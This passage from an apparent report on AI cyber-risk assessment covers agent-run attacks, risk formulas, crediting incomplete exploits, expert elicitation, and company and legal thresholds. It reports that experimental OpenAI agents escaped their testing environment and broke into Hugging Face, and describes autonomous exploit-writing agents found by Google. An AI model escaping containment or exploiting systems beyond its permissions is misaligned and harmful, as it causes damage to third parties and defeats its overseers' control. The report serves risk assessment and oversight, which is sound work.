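A finished program can become incomplete again when defenders learn to block it. In the past, a person had to spend time repairing it. If agents make the repairs, the attacker may hardly notice the interruption. An assessor who measures only once how much work a program still needs would miss the time this saves the attacker.

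#### How common autonomous attacks are

Most attackers appear to use agents for less than this. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the accounts' users, 80% had misused Claude Code, which is an agent, and about 67% had sought help with developing malware, but only 6.5% had used a model to move from one system to another inside a victim's network.

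The accounts are not a random sample, because Guru and colleagues included only those with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models. But the study gives assessors a reason to keep testing single outputs and conversations, because many attackers still use models mainly to prepare tools before an attack.

Even when an agent runs the attack, a person may cause the damage. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent found targets, obtained exploits and began attacks without human intervention. But the campaign's confirmed impact came from exploitation that the attacker carried out manually. If Unit 42 had counted only the attacks that the agent launched, it would have overstated the agent's contribution.

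#### Google's reports from late 2026

In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence team had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). But it had seen an attacker plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and other login details in under six hours, with agents correcting problems as they arose. By November, the team had identified what it called the first cases of attackers finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop".

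Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system named exploit_agent, which Google discovered on a server that its operator had left exposed. The system used several AI models together to look for flaws that the makers of popular web software had just fixed, then write and run exploits for them. A note in the settings called the system a "pilot".

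The server also held data stolen from victims, but this doesn't prove that exploit_agent stole it. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gave no number of victims and did not explicitly connect any exploit the system wrote to the theft. The server also contained other attack tools. Google's finding is therefore strong evidence that somebody had automated the steps from finding a flaw to running an exploit, but much weaker evidence of how often the exploits worked.

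The phrase "without a human in the loop" also applies only to those steps. Somebody had to build the system, set up the server and obtain access to the models. Google's data suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites, and a person probably chose that focus.

Google found that other attackers were using freely available agent systems, which can exploit simple flaws and change their approach based on the target's responses. For now, these systems sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that help defenders catch them. Some of those traces probably come from the loop's failed attempts. Google expects the systems to become harder to detect as they improve.

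People were also still publishing faulty exploits. After the makers of PHP, a widely used programming language for websites, fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of proofs of concept that did not work appeared online. Google complained of AI-written exploits whose authors claim that they work, and defenders had to check each one. The people who published these exploits had apparently never tested them properly. In the same few months, attackers were running systems that test and launch their own exploits, so an assessor who judged models by the published code would badly underestimate what an agent could do with the same flaw.

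### An incident with no human attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, OpenAI said its experimental agents had escaped their testing environment and used exposed login details and software flaws to reach parts of the platform's systems.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident in November, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI rejected the allegations and said it had investigated the incident, strengthened its security measures and published technical and independent reports.

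No person had asked for an attack on Hugging Face, although people had built the agents, paid for the computers and set up the testing environment. The usual question of which attackers could finish the model's work therefore had no useful answer. An assessor needs a separate threat model for this kind of event that starts with what an agent can reach and what it might gain there. A test that measures only how much the model helps a malicious user would miss such an event.

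### What people still have to contribute

The Hugging Face incident also shows that agents can select a target. GTG-1002's operators may have kept that decision because they wanted particular information or because a mistake could have exposed them, rather than because the agents couldn't make it. Records of real attacks don't show which steps people had to do themselves and which they chose to do. An assessor can test this by running the same agent on a practice network with and without human approval and comparing how far it gets.

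#### Judging whether it worked

Checking the agent's results seems to be the hardest part of people's work to hand over. An agent can test by itself whether a program got into the shop, but it has more trouble deciding whether a finding is new, whether a document is the one its operator wanted, or whether a flaw is worth pursuing.

The UK AI Security Institute used models to look for weaknesses in its own systems. One model found a serious chain of weaknesses for under £150 in charges, and charges for the whole project came to less than £1,000. Analyzing source code had looked cheap and easy to set up, but it took more human time than any other method. The models produced so many reports that only the most experienced engineers could pick out the important ones, and a novice attacker has no such engineers to ask.

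People also still direct the long research tasks that AI systems carry out at OpenAI. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Even the automated researcher it hopes to build by March 2028 is meant to work under human supervision.

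These tasks were not attacks, and OpenAI may keep people in charge by choice rather than because the system needs them. Research answers also often can't be checked quickly, whereas an attacker can quickly tell whether an exploit worked. Still, RAND's results came from challenges that took an agent less than an hour, so an assessor should be cautious about extending them to operations lasting days.

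#### Access and money

Attackers also need access to a capable model, which companies can revoke. Google calls the cost of advanced models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI. RAND spent less than US$20, but that covered only a small set of practice challenges. At US$20 per target, attacking 1,000 targets would cost US$20,000.

Some attackers avoid the cost by stealing access. Help Net Security reports that thieves have run up charges of more than US$100,000 in a day on victims' accounts, and up to US$1 million before anyone stopped them. Criminals resell stolen access for US$0.10 to US$25 per million tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge. A student may therefore find it easier to buy access to a model than to learn to repair code, although relying on criminals has its own risks.

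Access to the target can be harder to get. The criminals' zero-day exploit described earlier required a valid username and password, which better code repair would not have supplied.

#### How much the remaining work holds attackers back

Automating repair affects experts and novices differently. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours for an attack, including 25 hours of writing and repairing code. If an agent reduces those 25 hours to one, the attack takes 16 hours, so the expert is 2.5 times faster. Even if the agent did the coding instantly, the expert would still have 15 hours of other work.

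That calculation is for one attack at a time. If agents also do most of the other work, as they did for GTG-1002, the operator's attention limits how many attacks can run at once. An operator who spends ten minutes reviewing each sequence of agent work could supervise 48 sequences in an eight-hour day. At two minutes each, the operator could supervise 240 but would probably miss more of the agents' false claims.

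The student could not do the repair himself. Once an agent does it, his success depends on the remaining steps. Choosing any shop with weak security and paying a small bill take little skill, but recognizing that the agent has misunderstood the shop's defenses takes a good deal. An assessor should therefore list everything a person did during a successful run and have novices attempt each task, because even five minutes of human help may have required skill that a novice lacks.

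## Estimating how much risk an incomplete output adds

Tests with people and agents can show how likely each kind of attacker is to end up with a working program. To estimate risk from those chances, an assessor also needs to know how many attackers of each kind there are, what else could stop them, and how much harm a successful attack would do.

### One term at a time

The added risk is a sum over skill groups:

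ΔR = Σ N × (p₁ − p₀) × s × h

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ΔR | Harm that the output adds in a year |
| Σ | Add up the results for all skill groups |
| N | Number of people in the group who would try the attack in a year |
| p₀ | Chance that one of them finishes a working artifact by other means |
| p₁ | The same chance when he also has the incomplete output |
| s | Chance that the rest of the attack succeeds once the artifact works |
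| h | Harm from one successful attack, for example in dollars |

Each group has its own values of N, p₀, p₁, s and h. The invented example below covers only the finishing step, so it leaves out s and h.

| Group | People who try | Chance without the output | Chance with it | Added finishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 200 | 60% | 70% | 20 |
| Intermediates | 5,000 | 2% | 10% | 400 |
| Novices | 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 10 |
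| All | 105,200 | | | 430 |

Intermediates make up 93% of the added finishers, so a study of only novices and experts would miss nearly all of the effect. The uplift ratio from the first section would be a poor guide here, because it is 2 for novices and only 1.17 for experts, although the output adds twice as many expert finishers as novice ones.

Now suppose the novices can ask the model to help with repairs, and their chance of finishing rises to 2%. They add 1,990 finishers instead of 10, and the total rises to 2,410. That is more than five times the earlier total, even though the faulty program is the same, because the novices now have help repairing it.

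More finishers do not always mean much more harm. The next table adds invented values for s and h to the original 430 finishers.

| Group | Added finishers | Rest of attack succeeds | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20 | 50% | $1,000,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Intermediates | 400 | 10% | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Novices | 10 | 2% | $5,000 | $1,000 |

Experts are fewer than 5% of the added finishers but cause 83% of the added harm. With these values, the 1,990 novices would add only $199,000. An assessor who looked only at the number of finishers would focus on the novices instead of the experts.

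### Four ways to credit an incomplete output

An assessor who doesn't estimate each group's chances has to use a simpler rule, and the result in the example depends heavily on which rule they choose.

| Rule | How the assessor counts | Added finishers |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | The program does not work, so it adds nothing | 0 |
| Full credit | Everyone who tries can finish it | 104,970 |
| Proportional credit | Four of its five steps are done, so it gets 80% of full credit | 83,976 |
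| Change in chance | Each group counts by how much its chance of finishing rises | 430 |

Full credit gives 104,970 rather than 105,200 because 230 people would have finished anyway.

#### No credit

A threshold that gives no credit for incomplete outputs is hard to dispute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes one as a minimum standard for all developers, based on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had done so even once, so the first completion marks a clear change. A cutoff such as 5% would be harder to defend over 4% or 10%.

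The objection is that the rule gives no weight to partial progress. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps but finished none of its ten runs, so it would count the same as a model that failed at the first step, even though an expert might well be able to take over from step 16.

A measured completion rate of zero is also uncertain, since ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. The result also depends on the token budget. Anterola and colleagues report that performance improved by up to 59% when models could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of leveling off. They therefore propose fixing the budget in advance, but an attacker can exceed it.

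#### Full credit

Full credit makes most sense for code that people can copy. If one of the 140 experts who finish the program publishes it, the novices no longer need to repair anything. Full credit also suits harms so severe that avoiding one is worth many false alarms.

For most outputs, though, it greatly exaggerates the risk. In the example it gives 244 times as many finishers as the estimate by group. It also makes models hard to compare, because every faulty program gets the same score.

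#### Proportional credit

Counting completed steps shows progress that a pass-or-fail score misses. In the network attack, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps and Opus 4.6, released three months later, averaged 16. Neither completed a run, so both score zero under the no-credit rule.

The same test shows why the number of steps is a poor measure of risk. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 completed two of its ten runs and Mythos Preview completed six. Under proportional credit, they would get the same score. With only ten runs each, the difference in completions could be due to chance, but even a large and certain difference would not show up in the average number of steps.

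The average also combines completed and failed runs. For each model, ten runs averaging 22 steps total 220 steps. GPT-5.5 completed two runs of 32 steps each, so its eight failed runs averaged about 19 or 20 steps. Mythos Preview, the stronger model, completed six, so its four failed runs averaged only 7. On these figures, a person who took over a failed run would have about 12 steps left with GPT-5.5 and 25 with Mythos Preview.

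That calculation works only if the averages and the completions come from the same runs. This is uncertain for Mythos Preview, because an earlier report counted three completions for it. An assessor who wants to know how useful a model's failed runs are should average them separately.

The number of completed steps does not show how hard the remaining ones are. A program whose one remaining step has a 1% chance of success is much further from working than a program with four steps left that each have a 90% chance, because the chance that all four succeed is 66%.

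#### Change in chance

The last rule uses the quantity that the risk formula needs. It distinguishes between groups and leaves out people who would have succeeded anyway.

These probabilities are hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.01% to 0.02%, a trial would need about 235,000 novices in each group, more than twice the 100,000 in the example. A realistic trial might test 100 novices and see none succeed. That result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, or 3,000 of the 100,000 novices.

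If the figures for experts and intermediates were right, an assessor with that trial result could still estimate the total for all groups at between roughly 420 and 3,410. The range is wide, but it excludes both 0 and 104,970. A rough estimate by group is therefore more useful than a precise answer from either extreme rule, provided the assessor reports the range and says which assumption accounts for most of its width.

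### What the simple sum leaves out

#### More attacks and more attackers

The formula counts each person once, so it misses the extra attacks by experts who use the time the output saves them to attack more often. Suppose each expert who finishes makes one attack a year without the output and two with it. The output raises the number of experts who finish from 120 to 140, so their attacks rise from 120 to 280 a year. That increase of 160 attacks is eight times the 20 added finishers.

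Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, avoid this by giving the number of attempts its own term. Their formula for the risk from one kind of attack is:

Risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate the risk with and without AI, and any of the four terms can differ between the two calculations. They call a rise in the chance of success "efficacy uplift", and a rise in the number of attackers multiplied by attempts "volume uplift". A nearly working program could produce both, since it may help some people succeed for the first time and let others work faster.

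An incomplete output may also tempt people who would not otherwise have tried, and the simple sum misses them because it keeps N fixed. If most of these newcomers fail, they add few successful attacks, but their failures can still cost victims money. If an output draws in 10,000 more novices and each failed attempt costs $500 to investigate and clean up, that adds about $5 million, more than the intermediates and novices together add in the earlier table.

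#### Many weak attempts

A low chance of success per attempt matters less to an attacker who can make many attempts, like the student who tries his program on 1,000 shops. If the attempts are independent and each has a 0.5% chance of working, 100 of them have a 39% chance of at least one success. An assessor who takes p₁ from a test that allowed one attempt will therefore underestimate the chance of success for attackers who can easily make many attempts.

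Some attacks do most of their damage the first time they succeed. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) models how AI could help people develop worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, similar to WannaCry and NotPetya, which damaged data. If one group releases a worm that reaches most vulnerable computers, a second group's worm may have little left to damage. For such an attack, the assessor should estimate the chance that at least one group succeeds instead of adding up the number of groups expected to succeed. With 20 groups, raising each one's chance from 1% to 3% raises the chance of at least one success from 18% to 46%.

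#### Faults that help defenders or hurt victims

A fault can reduce the risk even when the program works. The attacker may break in but leave behind information that identifies him, which could prevent later attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover this case because it treats every step as either a success or a failure.

Some faults make the damage worse. A program meant to lock a company's files until it pays a ransom might lose the key, leaving the files locked even after payment. A fault in the code that limits where a worm spreads could let it spread far beyond its intended targets. An assessor should ask what a faulty program would do if someone ran it unrepaired, and add that harm to the estimate separately.

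### Costs and bottlenecks

The term s stands for everything that could stop the attack after the program works. How much a repair helps the attacker depends on those other obstacles.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) look at these obstacles in terms of cost, by which they mean the time, human effort and knowledge each stage requires and the difficulty of repeating the attack against many targets. They argue that the main danger is a sudden fall in the cost of stages that used to be high-cost or impossible for less skilled attackers.

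They first chose a set of typical attacks with the help of records of more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. For each attack, they identify the bottlenecks and design tests of how much a model lowers the attacker's costs at those points. They would then combine the results into a "cost differential score", perhaps giving more weight to common or critical attacks.

Under this approach, an incomplete program can count as adding risk even if it fails every test, because it may save an attacker time or supply knowledge he lacks. Some developers have used similar measures. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the AI company Magic set its limit at a tenfold drop in the cost of attacks, and OpenAI used an early version of its framework to check whether people completed important tasks more than twice as fast.

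Google DeepMind's published tests did not measure such savings. In each of 50 challenges, a model had to obtain a hidden string of text within 30 commands. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, solved 12 challenges and succeeded in 16% of 1,270 attempts. The other 84% counted as failures, even if they might have saved time for a person who took them over. The framework proposes a better measure, comparing how long a stage takes people with and without the model.

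Saving time at one stage helps an attacker only until another stage becomes the limit. In the previous section's example, an agent cut an expert's attack from 40 hours to 16. If he has 2,000 hours a year, he could now make 125 attacks instead of 50. But if he can make money from only 60 attacks a year, he has little reason to make more than 60, and the agent adds 10 attacks instead of 75.

An alternative route also reduces the value of a repair. If either a working exploit or a stolen password would get the attacker in, and the two are independent, his chance of access is:

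P = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the chance that the attacker gets in with the exploit, and b is the chance that he gets in with a password. If b is 60% and a repaired program raises a from 10% to 50%, his chance of access rises from 64% to 80%. The repair makes the exploit five times as likely to work but makes access only a quarter more likely. If he had no way to get a password, the same repair would make access five times as likely.

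Assessors can also misjudge where the bottleneck is. For one type of attack, Anterola and colleagues took the chance of success at each step from a study of ransomware, in which AI helped most with getting in and running code. Their own scenario was a takeover of a whole network, where the hardest steps for models were moving between machines and getting data out. Varying the chances at those two steps alone moved the chance of completing the attack from about 5% to about 12%. An exploit that gets an attacker into the network would help less in the takeover scenario than in the ransomware one, even if it needed the same repair in both.

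### Turning test scores into probabilities

Few studies measure p₁ directly, so risk modelers have to estimate it from models' test scores. Because no known formula converts those scores into p₁, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on structured questioning of experts, a practice taken from industries such as nuclear power.

#### A pilot with malware

The research organization SaferAI first tried this for one step of an attack, a criminal group's creation and use of malware. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses five hacking exercises from Cybench. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them.

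For each exercise, cybersecurity experts imagined a model that could solve that exercise but no harder ones. They estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help, discussed their answers, then estimated again. They had 15 minutes per exercise and started from professional forecasters' estimate that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI.

The experts thought models of early 2025 would raise the chance to between 30% and 35%, and a model that could solve even the hardest Cybench exercises would raise it to between 40% and 65%. By July 2026 the best models were solving about 93% of Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues, so the second estimate now applies to existing models and the test can no longer measure much further improvement.

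The experts worked in two groups, which reached quite different conclusions. In effect, they disagreed about whether criminals could finish a model's partial work. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard exercises would help them a great deal. The other thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that isolated exercises leave out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

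The pilot can't settle that disagreement. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers removed answers from two of them who had misunderstood what was being asked. Some participants also said that seeing the exercises in order of difficulty had raised their estimates. But the disagreement suggests that an assessor would learn more from testing whether people can repair a model's outputs than from giving the model more hacking exercises.

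#### A model of nine attacks

SaferAI's later work extended the method to nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to state espionage. Murray and colleagues first estimated the risk from each attack without useful AI, then divided the attack into steps and linked each uncertain term to a test score. For one attack, ransomware against small businesses, nine human experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range.

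The researchers joined these estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities of each depend on others. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each term from an expert's range and multiplies the values. This produces a distribution of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

This takes a lot of expert time. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for a single attack, covering ten terms at five levels of model ability. For the other eight attacks, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts.

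The simulated experts agreed fairly well with the human experts about the chances of success, differing by 6% on average. But they gave estimates up to 70% lower for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. The human experts also disagreed most with each other about those quantities. This suggests that a good repair trial would improve the estimate of p₁ but not the less certain parts of the risk estimate.

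The models estimated that AI systems available in late 2025 increased the risk from seven of the nine attacks. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more. The estimated risk fell for the other two attacks, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. According to the simulated experts, AI tools could mislead such attackers and slow them down, which is plausible for faulty outputs. But the experts' ranges also tended to be narrower than those in the estimates without AI, and this by itself lowers the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

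The experts base their risk estimate on the hardest task that a model can complete, so two models that solve the same tasks get the same estimate, even if one fails with nearly working programs and the other with nonsense. An assessor could correct for this by showing the experts a sample of each model's failures, along with any results on how many people managed to repair them.

The estimates also assume that attackers can use all of a model's abilities despite its safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets such access once safeguards improve. If the attacker needs the model to repair its output, the assessor would have to consider access at each stage, since the attacker might get the faulty program before the provider blocks the request to correct it.

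#### Adding up the harm

Estimates of harm need a starting point too. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, far above the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024. The range is so wide that nobody could detect an extra $1 billion in the total, so an assessor has to estimate an increase of that size from the separate terms.

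Past losses are little help in estimating the harm from attacks that have never happened. GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, which lists the research organization's risk models, describes a catastrophic attack on the US power grid as a blackout affecting around 100 million people for about a week. That would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid. For such an attack, h has to be estimated almost entirely by judgment.

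Anterola and colleagues made the most recent attempt at a total, using the $500 billion estimate. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks, about 73% of it from common, low-skill attacks such as phishing. In the earlier invented example, by contrast, experts caused 83% of the added harm.

Neither split is evidence about which group matters more. Anterola and colleagues say that the large share for low-skill attacks follows from how they divided the $500 billion between types of attack, and that their inputs are illustrative. They also leave out defenders' use of AI, which they think is most advanced against low-skill attacks. If defenders' AI prevented half of the added low-skill harm, the total would fall to about $43 billion.

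An assessor using this model to judge a faulty program should replace the general gain from AI with the change that the program makes for each group, then try several ways of dividing the existing harm between groups. If the program looks dangerous under only one of these divisions, the estimate depends mainly on the choice of division, and more precise data on repairs would not make it much more reliable.

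## Deciding whether a threshold is met and reporting the finding

An estimate of added risk doesn't determine how a developer should respond, so AI companies set capability thresholds in advance and decide whether the evidence on each model meets them. The thresholds describe what a model can do, so they apply to the model and not to a single faulty program. The program is evidence about the model, and its weight depends on how the threshold treats work that a person still has to do.

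### Help for people and action without them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds by what an AI system might help someone do or might do on its own. Thresholds about help cover cases where a person does part of the work. Of the three test conditions in the section on agents, repair through conversation is mainly relevant to thresholds about help, and repair by an agent with tools is relevant to thresholds about acting alone.

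Suppose the faulty shop program exploits an unreported flaw in popular software that the shop keeps up to date. An expert repairs the program in an hour, some intermediates repair it within a week, and the student never does. The table applies company thresholds listed by the Frontier Model Forum in 2026 to a model that regularly produces programs like this one.

| Company and level | What the threshold describes | Does the model meet it? |
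|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help for a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Depends on how many intermediates can finish the programs |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Possibly, as "enhancing"; the wording names no skill level |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Depends on the estimated harm, whoever finishes the programs |
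| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical unknown flaws before defenders can patch them | No, while a person has to repair the programs |
| Microsoft, High | Meaningful help for people of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks | Depends on the intermediates |
| Microsoft, Critical | Meaningful help for a low-skilled person, or enabling a well-resourced expert to use novel strategies against hardened targets | Possibly, because of the expert |
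| OpenAI, High | Removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, including by automating them | Possibly, if writing exploits was the bottleneck |
| OpenAI, Critical | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or novel attacks from a high-level goal alone | No, on a literal reading |

A program that only an expert can finish does not help the people of low to medium skill named in Microsoft's High level, but it might count at the higher Critical level, which includes experts. An assessor who worked upward and stopped at the first level the model did not meet would never consider whether it helps experts.

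OpenAI's High level is harder to apply. Both examples in its wording involve automation, which suggests that a program needing repair does not meet it. But if writing exploits was what held an expert back, a model whose faulty programs the expert can repair in an hour each has removed the bottleneck.

The Critical level requires "functional" exploits developed "without human intervention", and the shop program meets neither condition. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains the same threshold as finding and exploiting flaws "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs one correction per exploit fails the formal wording but arguably meets the explanation. OpenAI should say which reading it uses, because a near-miss could be judged differently under each.

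OpenAI reported that in expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploit chains. Its announcement doesn't say how often, if ever, the experts intervened. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said a later model "helped develop" working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. That wording also leaves the human contribution unclear, since people could have corrected a line in each exploit or written most of it.

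#### Biology gives more weight to expert work

OpenAI's biology thresholds, unlike its cybersecurity thresholds, mention experts. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human intervention. An unfinished design that only an expert could complete might therefore count toward Critical in biology.

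For known threats, an output gets a lower rating if only an expert could repair or complete it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places information that "requires expert interpretation to be actionable" in the lowest of three tiers. The middle tier includes advice that lets a novice troubleshoot successfully. If a protocol has two subtle faults that only an expert would notice, it seems to belong in the lowest tier unless the model can also help a novice find them.

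OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Most participants in Active Site's laboratory trial probably had less than that, so their low completion rate is weaker evidence about OpenAI's threshold than it may appear. OpenAI also measures a model's help against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so a trial whose control group uses today's search engines has a different baseline and could understate the gain.

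#### Wording that changes or lacks a definition

Companies revise these thresholds often. Since the Forum compiled its list, Anthropic has issued version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, but no change to a cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still assigning the "Critical" rating in November. A finding that a model "did not meet the threshold" means little unless it gives the threshold's wording and date.

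Even a current threshold leaves much to judgment. The Forum notes that companies qualify uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" without defining those words. It also leaves open whether small gains for many novices should count the same as a large gain for one attacker. The answer would matter in the previous section's example, where 400 more intermediates finished but none became an expert.

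### How a near-miss can go unnoticed

OpenAI starts with automated tests that have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a dangerous level. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert testing or laboratory studies. If the scores fall below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is not dangerous enough to need further safeguards.

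This could miss a model whose exploits are nearly always one line away from working, because its scores would be low. The framework allows the group to weigh all the available evidence, so testers can fix this fairly easily by sending the group a random sample of failed outputs with an expert's estimate of the repair time. If many of these outputs need only short repairs, that would be a good reason to ask for a deep dive.

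OpenAI already treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and gives that version the best supporting tools available. Neither precaution replaces a human repairer, because a model working at its best can still leave a fault that someone else could correct.

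### What the laws cover

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines that risk partly by the size of the harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A break-in at one shop would fall far short of this threshold, as would thousands of small break-ins unless they counted as one incident.

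The definition covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it covers cyberattacks only when the model itself acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". New York's RAISE Act makes much the same distinction.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its description of cyber risk is much broader, covering models that enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious people or increasing the damage they can do. The description includes exploit generation as an example and doesn't require the model to act alone.

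The table assumes that the harm is large enough for each law or code to apply.

| Case | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| An expert repairs a model's exploit and carries out the attack | Probably outside the cyberattack definition | Covered if the model significantly lowered barriers or increased the damage |
| A model writes a flawless exploit and a person carries out the attack | Probably outside as well | Covered on the same condition |
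| A person repairs the exploit, then an agent carries out the attack unsupervised | Probably covered | Covered on the same condition |
| An expert corrects a model's faulty weapons protocol | Covered if the model's help was expert-level | Covered on the same condition |

In California and New York, whether an attack meets the cyberattack definition depends less on faults in the code than on who carries out the attack. An attack that a person carries out with a flawless AI-written program is probably outside the definition, but one that an agent completes after a person repairs the code may be covered. It is harder to classify an attack in which an agent does the work and an operator takes a few minutes to approve each stage, as GTG-1002's operators did. A court would have to decide whether the operator's involvement was "meaningful", a word that SB 53 does not define.

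The weapons definition is hard to apply to a partially working output because it covers the level of the assistance, not whether the person succeeds. A protocol could be expert-level in most steps and contain one error that ruins the work. Counting the correct steps can't settle whether that protocol meets the definition. An assessor would do better to ask whether a competent human adviser might have made the same error and whether the user would have caught it.

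Exploits that a human completes can still come under California's SB 53 indirectly. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the framework that SB 53 requires, and the framework's middle cybersecurity tier covers substantial help to small organizations. Because SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its published framework, the company may have to manage a risk outside the law's own definition of a cyberattack. It is unclear whether California could enforce a commitment that goes further than that definition.

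OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework also defines severe harm more narrowly, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A worm that caused $5 billion in property damage would exceed California's financial threshold but fall well below OpenAI's. An assessor may therefore have to report two different findings about the same model.

### A comparison with unfinished firearms

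None of these laws specifies how much work can remain before a person's contribution becomes decisive. The American rule on firearm kits, discussed in the first section, can serve as a comparison, though it has no legal force for AI. It defines "readily" as a process that is "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", even if a quicker one exists. The agency considers time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of parts, expense, scope and feasibility.

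These last three factors also help describe a faulty program. Expense includes what the attacker pays for a test system or for help. Scope is how much of the item has to change, which for a program may be one line or half the file. Feasibility concerns whether finishing the item would damage or destroy it. Similarly, an attacker who tests software repairs on the live shop may reveal the flaw to its owners, who then fix it and make the exploit useless.

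The Supreme Court left the rule in place in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), and the later Texas injunction is narrow. The rule therefore apparently still applies to most people, though an appeal could change that.

The comparison has more important flaws than the Court's focus on beginners, noted earlier. The firearms rule classifies an object, whereas an AI threshold classifies the model that produced the output. A kit that takes one buyer 21 minutes to finish will take the next about as long, but a model that produces a repairable exploit on one attempt may produce a working one, or one that nobody can repair, on the next. An assessor therefore needs to examine many outputs, while a court can examine a single kit.

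Another difference is that someone who repairs an exploit can copy it for everyone who failed to repair theirs, whereas finishing a pistol produces only one pistol. The law also has to give fair warning of what counts as "readily", because a seller who misjudges it may be prosecuted. A developer can restrict a model while still unsure whether it meets the threshold.

### What a report should state

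Whatever threshold applies, other people should be able to check the decision, which they can't do if the report says only that a model "produced a non-functional exploit". The example report below gives the information they would need. Its shop program and all its results are invented. In the test, 60 people received the faulty program and another 60 started from nothing, with 20 people of each skill level in each group.

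| Item | Entry for the shop program |
|---|---|
| Threshold | OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity level, 2025 wording; Microsoft's High level, as listed in 2026 |
| Output as delivered | A complete program that stopped with an error in all five runs against a test copy of the shop |
| Faults | One fatal fault; the program worked after an expert corrected it |
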